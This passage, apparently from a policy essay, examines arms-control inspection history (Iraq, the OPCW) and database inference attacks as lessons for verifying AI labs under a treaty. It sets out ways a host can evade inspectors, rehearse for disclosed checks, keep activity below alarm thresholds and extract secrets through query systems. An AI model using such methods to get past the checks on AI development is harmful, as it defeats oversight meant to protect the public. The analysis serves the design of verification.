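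Rich Hooper, a former inspector interviewed in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, recalls hundreds of buildings at Tuwaitha behind an earth bank more than 30 metres high. Iraq had built the bank after Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981. Escorts took the inspectors to the declared buildings, and the bank hid what lay beyond. According to Hooper, every part of the weapons programme began at Tuwaitha. Davis and Kay estimate that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers.

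Critics had pointed out the weakness ten years earlier. After the Israeli attack, the head of the IAEA said that inspectors or French technicians would very probably detect any secret work at the reactor. Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated* reports that Roger Richter, who had just resigned as an inspector, disputed this before the US Senate. *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector* lists the objections: inspectors had to give notice, their authority was limited, and since 1976 all of those sent to Iraq had been Soviet or Hungarian. A host can influence the nationality of its inspectors, because the IAEA assigns an inspector to a country only if that country agrees.

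The agency had some stronger powers on paper. Under the standard agreement, it can make some routine visits without notice, according to the IAEA's glossary of inspection terms, but a surprise visit would have taken inspectors to the same four places. It could also request a special inspection of other places, a form of challenge query, if it found a state's information inadequate. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, blames a wider assumption that treaty members would keep their promises, so the agency only had to verify what they declared.

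Iraqi officials knew well how IAEA inspections worked. David Kay, who led several of the 1991 inspections, says in a UN oral history, *Interview with David Kay* (2000), that a country always knew exactly where IAEA inspectors were going, and that Iraq nearly always had a seat on the agency's board. Kay later talked to Jafar Jafar, the chief scientist of Iraq's weapons programme. By Kay's account, Jafar chose a method of enriching uranium that the United States had abandoned in the 1940s as inefficient, partly because he knew that nobody would look for it.

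### A plan that fitted between two visits

Iraq also planned to misuse material that the inspectors did check. It owned highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a research reactor or a bomb. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to turn the uranium into one or two weapons, according to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998). On 27 November, the IAEA announced that its inspectors had accounted for all the material under its supervision, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990).

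The announcement was probably correct, since the uranium was still there. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraqis later admitted to UN inspectors they had intended to divert all of it after the November visit. They expected to have the metal ready for a weapon by April 1991. Inspections took place every six months, according to the London Review of Books (1991), so the next would have been due around May.

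The dates suggest that the planners worked around the schedule, but don't prove it. The admission comes second-hand, and a government expecting a war had other reasons to hurry. The war stopped the plan before anyone could find out whether it would have worked.

Random dates would have made the plan much riskier without adding any visits. A five-month project that starts the day after an inspection escapes a six-monthly schedule entirely. Suppose the agency had instead drawn two dates a year, independently and at random. The chance that both would fall outside those five months is

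(7/12)² ≈ 0.34

The inspectors would then have had about a 66% chance of arriving while the uranium was missing. But a random date would not have taken them into the undeclared buildings.

### Notice and surprise in June 1991

In April 1991, the UN Security Council made inspections a condition of the ceasefire. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles, and to help the IAEA with the nuclear programme. Inspectors could now go anywhere in the country at any time.

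The first nuclear team, in May, found most of the declared uranium but no weapons work. It found the suspect buildings at Tuwaitha stripped, and some appeared to have been wrecked further after the bombing. As the team left, American satellites photographed Iraqis digging up large discs that they had buried near the site before the inspectors came. An analyst had seen the same unusual shapes at another site during the war.

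A second team went to find the discs. At first it announced its visits in advance, as inspectors had before, because Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, had told them to give Iraq 24 hours' notice, or 48 if possible. The United States also refused to let the team show its photographs to the Iraqis. When Iraqi officials asked what the team was looking for, the inspectors couldn't answer without revealing an American secret.

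The inspectors named the place they wanted to see, but the next morning their escorts drove them somewhere else, which they discovered with a satellite navigation receiver. Guards at a nearby camp refused to let them in, but Kay and two colleagues climbed onto the roof of their Land Rover, looked over the fence and saw men moving the objects. Iraq opened the camp three days later, after high-level protests, but the objects were gone.

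Kay concluded that he would find nothing as long as he told the Iraqis the day before where he was going. They had bugged the team's hotel rooms and bus, so the inspectors made plans while walking beside noisy roads. American intelligence had traced the discs to another military base, a short drive past the first. When the Iraqis asked where the team was going the next day, Kay said "toward" the first base.

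On the day, his driver let the escorts go ahead, made a U-turn across the motorway and reached the gate of the second base before them. The commander refused to open it but let inspectors climb a water tower. Ninety seconds into their video, dust rose behind the base as lorries left through a back exit that the satellite photographs had not shown. Other inspectors drove after the lorries, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, according to the United Nations chronology *UNSCOM*. The inspectors photographed a convoy of more than 85 vehicles carrying magnets for calutrons, the enrichment machines that Jafar had chosen.

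On 7 July, with the Security Council threatening stronger sanctions, Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported uranium. Thorne and Baute both credit surprise with much of this progress. The two attempts in June support their view, because the same team looked for the same objects twice within a week, and the main difference was how much notice it gave.

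But surprise worked only because the inspectors knew where to go. If they had picked an Iraqi military base at random, they would almost certainly have chosen the wrong one. They were also lucky that an analyst recognised the discs and that the commander offered them his water tower. Inspectors can sample at random from a known set of records, but they usually need a tip to find a hidden site.

Iraq objected to the team's behaviour as well as its choice of sites. Its ambassador to the UN complained that some inspectors acted "as if they are a colonial power", according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

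### Hidden and destroyed documents

In September 1991, an intelligence tip led inspectors to two buildings in central Baghdad, where they found many documents from the weapons programme. Iraqi guards wouldn't let them leave the car park with the documents, and the televised standoff lasted several days. The inspectors kept a progress report describing work on a nuclear bomb, and payrolls and organisation charts showing the programme's size. Thorne attributes the find to a security lapse, so the success of a surprise inspection again depended on an Iraqi mistake.

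Iraq had already secretly destroyed other evidence, including equipment and documents, in the summer of 1991. Baute calls this its most damaging act of concealment. Inspectors later had to dig in the desert to count what was left. A surprise visit can't recover destroyed records, and a host without them also loses the means to prove that it has stopped. If an AI lab deleted the logs of a forbidden project, it could not later show that the project was over.

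Iraqi officials coordinated the hiding of weapons material over low-powered radios. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), they also repeatedly refused inspectors access to military and security sites between March 1996 and October 1997. UNSCOM agreed in March 1996 to special rules on advance notice for such sites, but the disputes continued.

Inspectors learned the details of the 1990 diversion plan from Iraq's own disclosures in August 1995, not from surprise inspections. Hussein Kamel, the president's son-in-law and former head of the weapons programmes, had left the country. The government expected him to talk, so it disclosed the plan first and handed over large quantities of documents. The history *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds that Iraq consistently conceded in public only what its opponents already knew.

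Through patient work on the records, Baute's colleagues had also learned how the programme kept its documents, so by then they could insist on seeing the original reports that were still missing. Iraq had previously offered a spokesperson for each technical subject, but now let inspectors talk to all the relevant staff. An inspector at an AI lab could similarly learn how its scheduler records jobs, notice a gap in the records, and question the people who ran the jobs.

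### Eavesdropping through the inspections

In January 1999, Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop on Iraq's government, and that Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, found the evidence convincing. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), Annan's spokesman rejected this account of Annan's views. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) reports that UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, answered "Absolutely not!" when asked whether his inspectors were spies.

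Two days after the first report, American and UN officials confirmed much of it. Lippman and Gellman (1999) report in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that inspectors carried commercial radio scanners in 1996 and 1997 and recorded the coded messages of Saddam Hussein's closest security forces. Couriers took the recordings to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States.

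UNSCOM's leaders knew of this operation and had a legitimate reason for it, since the scanners picked up orders to hide weapons material from the inspectors. But the men who hid the material also belonged to Saddam Hussein's inner circle, so the same recordings could help a government that wanted to overthrow him. American officials denied that this was their purpose and called any unrelated intelligence a by-product of the search.

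In March, Gellman described a second operation that UNSCOM had not approved. The commission had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and inspectors used to drive out to collect the tapes. In 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives. The antennas they hid inside picked up ordinary military communications, which had little to do with banned weapons.

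The evidence for this second operation is weaker because it rests on unnamed officials and classified documents. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that the White House and State Department would not comment directly. They also stopped repeating an earlier flat denial that the United States had placed agents on UN teams. Rolf Ekeus, Butler's predecessor, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything strange.

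### How far Iraq's fear was justified

Iraq had long claimed that the inspections were a cover for espionage, and the United States had replied that Iraqi concealment made intrusive inspections necessary. Gellman concludes that both claims were probably right. Iraq had good reason to fear spying, even though it also had weapons work to hide.

The two operations call for different safeguards. The scanners resemble a secret query in that inspectors collected records for a proper purpose and then passed them to governments with other interests. A treaty could reduce this risk by limiting what inspectors may take away. The hidden antennas, if the story is true, were part of a routine system that Iraq had accepted, so refusing surprise visits would not have kept them out. To guard against this, an AI lab would need to check the inspectors' equipment or insist on a sealed machine. Ekeus's doubts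 suggest that even a host that examines the equipment may miss something.

American officials told Gellman they had considered that the spying might discredit international arms control. They went ahead because the stakes in Iraq were high and they thought discovery was unlikely. A state that sent inspectors into a rival's AI lab might reason the same way, since learning a training method could be worth more to it than knowing about Iraqi troop movements was to the United States.

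A State Department spokesman called Iraq a unique case because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. Under a voluntary AI treaty, the inspecting side might be deterred from spying because a state that caught inspectors doing it could leave, although by then it would already have lost the secrets.

Information also reached governments through UNSCOM's normal work. Kay took his teams to a facility in Bahrain, where intelligence officers briefed them before inspections and sometimes questioned them afterwards. He defends this as a fair exchange, because officers who knew what the inspectors had found could give better leads next time. He says Ekeus told him to go there, but Ekeus told Gellman that in 1991 he had stopped American team leaders from reporting directly to Washington. Both accounts may be true if Ekeus objected only to reports that bypassed him.

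Iraq shut out UNSCOM's inspectors after American and British bombing in December 1998, and a year later the Security Council replaced the commission with UNMOVIC. According to Hymans (2014), the Council modelled UNMOVIC on the IAEA's Iraq team and put Blix in charge. The Washington Institute says that major Western countries had supplied much of UNSCOM's staff and money, while UNMOVIC was closer to the rest of the UN system.

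This made inspectors less dependent on the governments most likely to misuse their access, but it did not give them their own satellites. Any inspectorate that relies on governments for tips has to decide what to tell them in return, and a host will want to know what will be shared before it opens its records.

### Short notice and random dates

The IAEA drew lessons from Tuwaitha, and in 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing agreements with the agency. A state that accepts it must declare much more of its nuclear work and let inspectors see more places. Inspectors can ask to visit any building on a nuclear site, even one with no declared material, which would have covered the hidden work at Tuwaitha.

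The IAEA's glossary gives these notice periods:

| Visit | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| Routine, where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 24 hours |
| Routine, elsewhere | One week |
| Routine, unannounced | None |
| Additional Protocol, normal case | 24 hours |
| Additional Protocol, another building on a site where inspectors are already working | Two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances |

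Under the Additional Protocol, the agency must give written notice of its reasons and planned activities. The host can ask for limits that protect commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can still do what they need to rule out undeclared work. The chemical weapons treaty provides for challenge inspections, which the next section covers.

Nuclear inspections can still work when the host has two hours to prepare, even though Iraq emptied a base in minutes, because nuclear material leaves traces. Inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and analyse the particles for enriched uranium, which Baute calls one of the most effective tools in nuclear verification. An AI lab could rewrite a log within two hours and leave no comparable trace unless someone had already fixed the log's contents.

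The agency uses random selection at plants that enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. The centrifuges are connected in groups called cascades, and their design is a commercial secret that could also help someone build a bomb. A plant licensed to make reactor fuel could rearrange its cascades to make weapons material instead. Inspectors therefore visit the cascade halls at short notice to look for new pipes or valves, measure radiation and take samples.

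The host limits what inspectors learn on site. In its guidance for plant designers, the IAEA suggests fixed inspection routes that let inspectors see the pipes but not the secret technology. Covers can hide any secret technology that the route has to pass. The host therefore knows where inspectors will walk and what they will look for, but not when they will come.

The agency also aims to check a random sample of at least 20% of the uranium passing through the plant. If an operator falsifies the records of five cylinders and each has a 20% chance of selection, the chance that inspectors pick at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With ten cylinders, it rises to 89%.

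A cylinder could still leave the plant before the inspectors arrive. To prevent this, the operator can file its figures in an electronic "mailbox" almost as soon as the work is done, before it knows which days inspectors will check. Inspectors then come at short notice on a random date and compare the figures with the plant. The IAEA notes that this can achieve the same coverage with fewer days of inspection. The method doesn't help with plants the state has never declared. To find those, the agency still needs the wider access of the Additional Protocol and often a tip about where to look.

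## The chemical weapons treaty: challenge inspections, managed access and restricted analysis

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its member states from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague routinely visit declared sites. Any member can also request a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not, for example after a tip about a hidden weapons plant. OPCW inspectors can visit almost as wide a range of places as inspectors could in Iraq, but the host has agreed to this in advance and keeps the right to protect its secrets.

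### From the request to the report

Article IX of the treaty (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) sets out who can request an inspection and who can stop it. The requesting state writes to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council of 41 member states. The state must describe the suspected violation and supply "all appropriate information" behind its suspicion, but it can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel.

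The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, three-quarters of all its members must vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Blocking the inspection therefore takes 31 votes, and if both countries sit on the Council, any nine other members can prevent a block by not voting for it. The inspection goes ahead unless the Council blocks it, whereas the Council normally needs two-thirds of its members to act, according to Trapp (2019) in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

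The time limits come from Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Most of them count from the inspectors' arrival at an agreed point of entry, such as an airport:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Host learns the location | At least 12 hours before arrival |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival |
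| Host accepts the proposed perimeter or suggests another | 24 hours after arrival |
| Inspectors reach the perimeter | 36 hours after arrival |
| Inspectors enter the site | 108 hours after arrival |
| Inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the host agrees to extend it |

If the two sides disagree about the perimeter, they can negotiate for up to 72 hours at the site. The host's alternative perimeter must include the whole requested area, so the host can gain time but can't exclude a building.

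If inspectors give the minimum notice, a host can keep them out for 120 hours after it learns where they are going. For up to 24 of those hours, nobody has to record what leaves the site. In 1991, Iraq needed only minutes to get its lorries moving. After the unrecorded period, the host may keep the record itself until the inspectors arrive. The inspectors can then check departing lorries, within limits, but not people or private cars.

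Chemical traces make up for some of this delay. Inspectors can take air, soil, wipe and waste-water samples in a 50-metre-wide band around the perimeter as soon as they reach it, while still negotiating entry. An AI lab's records leave no such traces, and an employee could carry the most important ones out in a pocket. A treaty that copied this timetable would therefore have to secure the records before the host received notice.

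The treaty also limits what the accusing state can learn. That state's nationals can't join the inspection team, though it may send an observer if the host agrees. The observer can talk to their embassy throughout and make recommendations to the team, but sees only what the host allows. The inspectors may not document information clearly unrelated to the suspicion or keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

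Within 20 days of the inspection, the host receives a draft report and can ask the OPCW to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report must describe how much access the host gave. The Council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost.

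### What the host may cover up

The host has to let the inspectors in, but the two sides negotiate what they may see in each place. This arrangement is called managed access. Part X lists measures that the host can use to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and most have an obvious counterpart in an AI lab:

| Measure in the treaty | Possible counterpart in an AI lab |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers from offices | Remove business plans and customer contracts |
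| Shroud displays, stores and equipment | Cover custom hardware while inspectors count the chips |
| Log off computers and turn off instruments that display data | None, since the computers hold most of the evidence |
| Restrict sample analysis to listed chemicals and their breakdown products | Run software that reports only listed activities |
| Have inspectors pick a set share of the buildings | Have inspectors pick a set share of the projects |
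| In exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to some areas | Let one inspector read the most sensitive code |

A host that covers something must make every reasonable effort to show that what it covered has no link to the suspected violation. Managed access gives the host some choice in how to do this. It might lift part of a shroud, for instance, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. An inspector who still isn't satisfied can't remove the cover and can only record the host's refusal in the report.

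Several countries have practised challenge inspections on their own sites. John Walker of the British Foreign Office summarised the British trials for a workshop that Tucker (2002) describes in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. One lesson was that a host that prepares carefully can give some form of access to any building, however sensitive. Another was that inspectors became suspicious when the host seemed too helpful, because they felt the host was leading them. Walker advised inspectors to follow audit trails, look for anomalies and avoid letting the use of equipment dominate the visit.

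These trials are encouraging, but the hosts were testing their own procedures and had no weapons to hide. Tucker adds that the trials by various countries all used teams of about ten people, and a large military or industrial site might need many more.

### Letting inspectors choose, up to a limit

One of the treaty's measures is random selective access, in which the host asks the inspectors to choose a certain number or percentage of the buildings to inspect. The same method can apply to the rooms or contents of a sensitive building, and the two sides can agree to use it for vehicles leaving the site.

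It is an early form of a random draw with a cap on exposure. Suppose a building has 40 rooms and the inspectors may enter eight. The host knows that they will see exactly 20% of the rooms, but it can't tell which ones to clean. If inspectors choose m of N rooms blindly and v rooms contain evidence, their chance of finding some is

1 − C(N − v, m) / C(N, m)

If only one room contains evidence, the inspectors have a 20% chance of finding it. If four rooms do, their chance of finding some rises to about 61%, although they still see only eight rooms. The method is therefore better at finding a large programme than a single hidden workshop. It also depends on speed, because a host that learns which rooms were chosen an hour before the visit can clean just those eight.

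Inspectors can choose the rooms deliberately, despite the name. If a tip narrows the search to ten rooms, they can use all eight choices there and find a single workshop 80% of the time. But an inspector who secretly works for a rival could also choose the eight rooms with the most valuable secrets. If the inspectors drew lots, any given secret would have only a 20% chance of exposure. Free choice therefore suits a challenge inspection based on good intelligence, while a random draw is safer for routine visits, when inspectors have no particular suspicion.

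An AI lab would need to define the cap in terms of projects, files or log entries. A single server may hold the logs of every project, so a limit of eight rooms would protect very little.

### Software that reports only listed chemicals

The limit on sample analysis was a condition of American support for the treaty. Inspectors identify chemicals with a gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer. The chromatograph separates a mixture into its components, which come out at different times, and the spectrometer records a pattern that identifies each one. According to NIST, the US government's measurement institute, the only way to find a weapons agent in the early 1990s was to examine the whole data file in detail. This could also reveal a company's secret ingredients.

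In 1995, Steve Stein of NIST began developing AMDIS, a program to solve this problem. AMDIS extracts the pattern of each component and compares it with a library of weapons agents and the chemicals used to make them. It can also check how long the component took to come out, which reduces false alarms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a guide for American companies, explains that the program counts a match above 80% as an identification and displays only the target chemical. Inspectors call this "blinded" mode. In "open" mode, they can also use commercial libraries to identify other substances.

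Restricted analysis under the chemical weapons treaty is the nearest working precedent for sealed analysis software at an AI lab. The instrument analyses everything in the sample, but the inspector learns only whether it contains something on an agreed list. Inspectors enforce this limit by simpler means than the cryptography of a sealed machine. They seal the instrument when they leave it unattended, and the OPCW removed the commercial libraries from the computer's hard disc after some member states worried about them.

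The OPCW tried the method at 13 working plants in 13 countries between September 2006 and March 2008. All the plants handled chemicals from Schedule 2, one of the treaty's three lists. Inspectors found no undeclared listed chemicals in their samples, according to the OPCW's *Report on Schedule 2 Sampling and Analysis Start-Up Period* (2008). Only two of the 13 inspections ran in blinded mode. In the other 11, the host accepted open mode, which the OPCW had recommended because the extra libraries help settle ambiguous results.

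This shows that the offer of protection can persuade hosts to accept an inspection even if few use it. But these were planned visits to declared plants, with five days' notice and good cooperation. A lab worried about revealing its training methods would be much less likely to waive the protection, and a state accused of cheating might insist on it.

The blinded check is also a disclosed query, and the host can rehearse for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security told companies where to download AMDIS and offered to send a team before the inspection to test the plant's samples against the OPCW library. The bureau meant this to help honest companies explain harmless by-products, but a dishonest company could use the same rehearsal to find out whether it had cleaned its equipment well enough. The plant's staff also usually take the official sample, at points the plant has named in advance.

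Rehearsal helps a chemical plant less than it would help an AI lab. If the software finds nerve agent in a tank, the plant has to clean the tank or stop production, whereas a lab under a signed plan can reword its log and try again.

### Novichok and the limits of a list

A program that reports only listed substances will not report a new one. In the OPCW's trial, the library had no data on three of the four Schedule 2 chemicals that one plant had declared, so a blinded search could not have identified them.

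A state that invents a new weapon can exploit the same gap deliberately. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret, and the treaty's schedules did not list them when the treaty took effect. In the *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain accuses Russia of using a Novichok agent in England in 2018, which led to the death of Dawn Sturgess. Russia denies responsibility. Member states did not agree to add Novichok agents to the schedules until November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020.

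The treaty had always banned these agents as weapons, because it covers any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as one. But managed access lets a host restrict sample analysis to chemicals on the schedules. In 2018, a host could therefore have kept an unlisted agent out of the results, even if inspectors had put a sample of it into their machine.

The OPCW has tried to narrow the gap. Laboratories submit new data for the library, outside experts check them, and the Executive Council approves additions. *Chemical Analysis in Verification* (Forman and Gregg, 2014) reports that the library covered more than 5,000 scheduled chemicals by 2014. It also reports that scientists had registered more than 110 million new substances and sequences since the schedules were written in 1993, though most could never serve as weapons. The OPCW (2024) now also collects data on some unlisted chemicals.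 An OPCW draft decision covers breakdown products and by-products of known agents, which could reveal that a plant had made an agent even after the agent was gone.

Each addition needs the approval of a body of states, so a cheat can learn what the library contains and design around it. The same problem would be worse for a list of forbidden AI training methods, because an automated research programme would produce new methods. The lab would have good reasons to keep them secret, and the inspectors would have no description of them to search for.

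Sealed software could report how many of a lab's experiments matched nothing on its list without revealing what those experiments were. A high number might justify a closer look, but an honest lab doing original research would also have a high number. Inspectors could instead lift the restriction when they had stronger evidence. The OPCW does this in investigations of alleged chemical weapons use, in which analysts may look for chemicals outside the library. In AI, the forbidden research might already have succeeded by the time inspectors had such evidence.

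### Why no state has used the right

As far as public records show, no state had requested a challenge inspection by late 2026, more than 29 years after the treaty took effect. By 2002, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States of violations at Guantanamo Bay, but Tucker reports that neither dispute led to a request. About two years later, the Arms Control Association noted that still no state had requested one, despite public and private accusations of cheating.

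Tucker gives several reasons why states are cautious about requesting inspections. A request has political drawbacks, may expose the intelligence sources behind it, and may prompt the accused state to demand an inspection in return. The prospect of a return inspection would weigh heavily in an AI treaty, since the states best able to accuse a rival would probably have leading labs of their own.

States also have reason to fear an empty result. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a rival is hiding weapons, and an inspection has a 50% chance of finding them if they exist. If the inspectors find nothing, the government should still be about 67% sure, because

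(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.67

Other governments may nonetheless treat the result as an acquittal, and the Council may ask whether the accuser abused its right. Tucker thinks inspectors are unlikely to find anything as clear as filled munitions. They are more likely to find a pattern of anomalies, and the accused state could dispute each one.

Members also had gentler options. According to Trapp, the OPCW dealt with most failures to carry out the treaty through informal clarification, technical help and deadlines set by the Council. Trapp says these methods worked well until the use of chemical weapons in Syria, after which geopolitical disputes divided the organisation.

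Syria is the strongest case against the view that the gentler options were enough. It joined the treaty in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of its declared stockpile by the following year. Lawfare's *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) reports that Bashar al-Assad's government went on using chemical weapons. Inspectors were still dealing with remnants of the programme in 2026, two years after Assad fell. Challenge inspections exist to find undeclared weapons, yet *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still called requesting one "uncharted territory".

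Russia, Syria's powerful ally, probably could not have stopped an inspection in the Council, because blocking one takes 31 of the 41 votes. It could have helped Syria more easily afterwards. A finding that Syria had broken the treaty would need 28 votes, so 14 members could prevent it, and Russia has a veto in the UN Security Council. A state deciding whether to accuse a great power's ally has to consider both the inspection and what will happen if it finds a violation.

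In November 2026, Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. This suggests that states now prefer routes other than challenge inspections. Such an investigation starts from evidence of an attack, so it can't help with a weapon that hasn't been used.

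The right to request a challenge inspection may deter some cheating even if nobody uses it, because a host can't be sure that its rivals will stay too cautious to make a request. But, as with Lazear's hidden patrols, deterrence depends on how likely the host thinks detection is, and each year without a request gives it more reason to think the chance is near zero. In 2002, some officials and analysts already feared that the right would lose its credibility unless someone used it soon.

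### Inspections without an accuser

Under an AI treaty, an anomaly in computing activity could automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without any state having to make an accusation. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) propose this for a future AI inspectorate that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and patterns in cloud computing, among other data. They argue that states tend not to use the challenge right when a great power backs the violator, so verification can't depend on a state's willingness to accuse.

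Their study, published by Uppsala University, draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used inspectors from the two parties 95% of the time and inspectors from an international institution 4.9% of the time. Treaties with many members used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

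These figures support an international inspectorate with its own sensors, at least if the treaty has many members. They cover who inspected and by what means but not how inspections began, so they don't show that automatic triggers would work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave their findings on challenge inspections for later research.

False alarms are a serious objection to the proposal. If the inspectorate checks 200 data centres each week, and each check has a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging an innocent centre, there will be about 52 false alarms a year. Suppose two real violations are also flagged and every alarm triggers an inspection. Then 52 of the 54 inspections will find nothing, and each of those 52 may expose an innocent lab's secrets. The OPCW's laboratory warns that even one false identification of a chemical can have far-reaching political effects. Under the chemical treaty,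 an accuser who makes unfounded requests may be rebuked and billed, but such penalties would not prevent false alarms caused by a faulty sensor.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more violations through, and a lab that knew the threshold could keep its work just below it. A dishonest host could also set off alarms on purpose until the inspectors stopped taking them seriously. The states would still have to agree on the threshold, so they would argue about the design of the trigger rather than about individual accusations. They would also have to renegotiate it often, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months.

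An alarm could instead trigger a request for an explanation. Article IX already lets a state ask another to explain a suspicious situation within ten days, without an inspection. An AI inspectorate could automatically order the lab to preserve its records and explain the anomaly, then send inspectors only if the explanation was inadequate. Most false alarms would then take the lab a few days' work to resolve, without exposing its secrets. A guilty lab would gain time to invent a story, but the story would have to fit records the lab could no longer change.

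## What freely chosen questions reveal: attacks on statistical databases

Statistical databases let outsiders ask questions about private records without seeing them. A hospital might give researchers counts and averages but no patient's file. A sealed machine at an AI lab would do much the same for an inspector. Over several decades, researchers have shown that people can often recover single records from answers that look harmless. Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that every statistic contains small traces of the data behind it, and someone who combines enough statistics can work out facts about one person.

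### Subtracting one total from another

A database can refuse to answer questions about very small groups. In 1979, Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* how to get around this rule. They invented a database of 12 university employees that answers only questions about groups of two to ten people. Dodd is the only woman who is a professor of computer science, so the database won't give the salary for that description. But it will answer two broader questions:

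- The five women earn $90,000 in total.
- The four women who are not computer science professors earn $75,000 in total.

So Dodd earns $15,000. A minimum group size of three, like the one in the auditor-in-a-box prototype, would not have protected her, because both totals cover at least four people.

The questioner doesn't need a new trick for each person. One group of suitable size, called a general tracker, can expose any record in the database. If k is the minimum group size and n the number of records, the tracker must contain between 2k and n − 2k records. The seven men qualify here. The men and Dodd together earn $119,000, the women (including Dodd) earn $90,000, and all 12 employees earn $194,000. The first two totals count everyone once and Dodd twice, so

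119,000 + 90,000 − 194,000 = 15,000

Denning and colleagues found that almost all databases have a general tracker, which is usually easy to find. They concluded that severe limits on group size would make a database useless without making it secure.

An inspector could isolate one project at an AI lab in the same way, by asking how much computing time all the projects on a cluster used, then how much the projects outside one small category used. Each question looks like a reasonable check on the lab's total computing.

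### Twenty yes-or-no questions

Limiting answers to yes or no doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a lab's best training recipe depends on five settings, each with 16 options. There are 16⁵ = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible recipes. An inspector can number them and ask whether the lab's recipe is in the upper half of the list. Each answer halves the remaining list, so 20 answers identify the recipe.

Banning follow-up questions would not help either. The inspector could prepare 20 questions in advance, each asking for one binary digit of the recipe's number.

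The lab has some protection if the inspector doesn't know which possibilities to ask about. Yes-or-no questions can quickly identify the right one among a million known possibilities, but they are a poor way to learn about an idea that nobody outside the lab has had. An inspector from a rival lab would know many more of the possibilities.

### Rebuilding a database from inaccurate answers

A database could also make its answers slightly wrong. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, worked out how wrong they would have to be. Suppose there are n records, and each contains a secret xᵢ that is either 0 or 1, such as whether a project used a certain technique. Each question picks a group of records q, and the system returns the group's total plus an error:

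a_q = Σ xᵢ (over all i in q) + e_q

If the errors are much smaller than √n (|e_q| = o(√n)), someone who asks about enough random groups can recover all but a small fraction of the secrets.

The attacker looks for a guess at the whole database that fits every answer. Suppose the database has 10,000 records and a guess is wrong about 400 of them. A random group contains about half of the wrong records, and some of the mistakes cancel out, so the guess will typically miss the group's true total by about √400 / 2 = 10. If the system's errors never exceed 2, a guess that fits the answers can't miss the true total by more than 4. Most random questions would therefore rule this guess out, and enough questions would rule out nearly every guess that is badly wrong. The attacker can find a good guess quickly with linear programming, a standard optimisation method, instead of trying guesses one by one.

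This result means that small databases need proportionally larger errors than large ones. With a million records, √n is 1,000, so errors of that size would change a count of the whole database by only 0.1%. With 100 records, √n is 10, or 10% of the whole. A lab with 100 research projects would have to add large errors to its answers to protect information about those projects.

### The attack on Diffix

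Diffix, a commercial system from the company Aircloak, stood between an analyst and a database and let the analyst ask unlimited questions. Aircloak advertised it as compliant with European privacy law and reported a favourable evaluation by France's data protection authority.

Diffix let analysts ask only for counts, using a restricted form of SQL, a common database language. It suppressed small counts, altered extreme values and banned many operators, including OR. It also added random noise to each answer, and added more when the question had more conditions. The noise depended on the wording of the question and the records it covered, so an analyst could not average it away by repeating the question.

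From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered up to $5,000 for a successful attack. Cohen and Nissim (2018) describe theirs in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*. They wanted to find out which loans in a table of 827 from a Czech bank had the status "C", and they knew only the clients' identification numbers.

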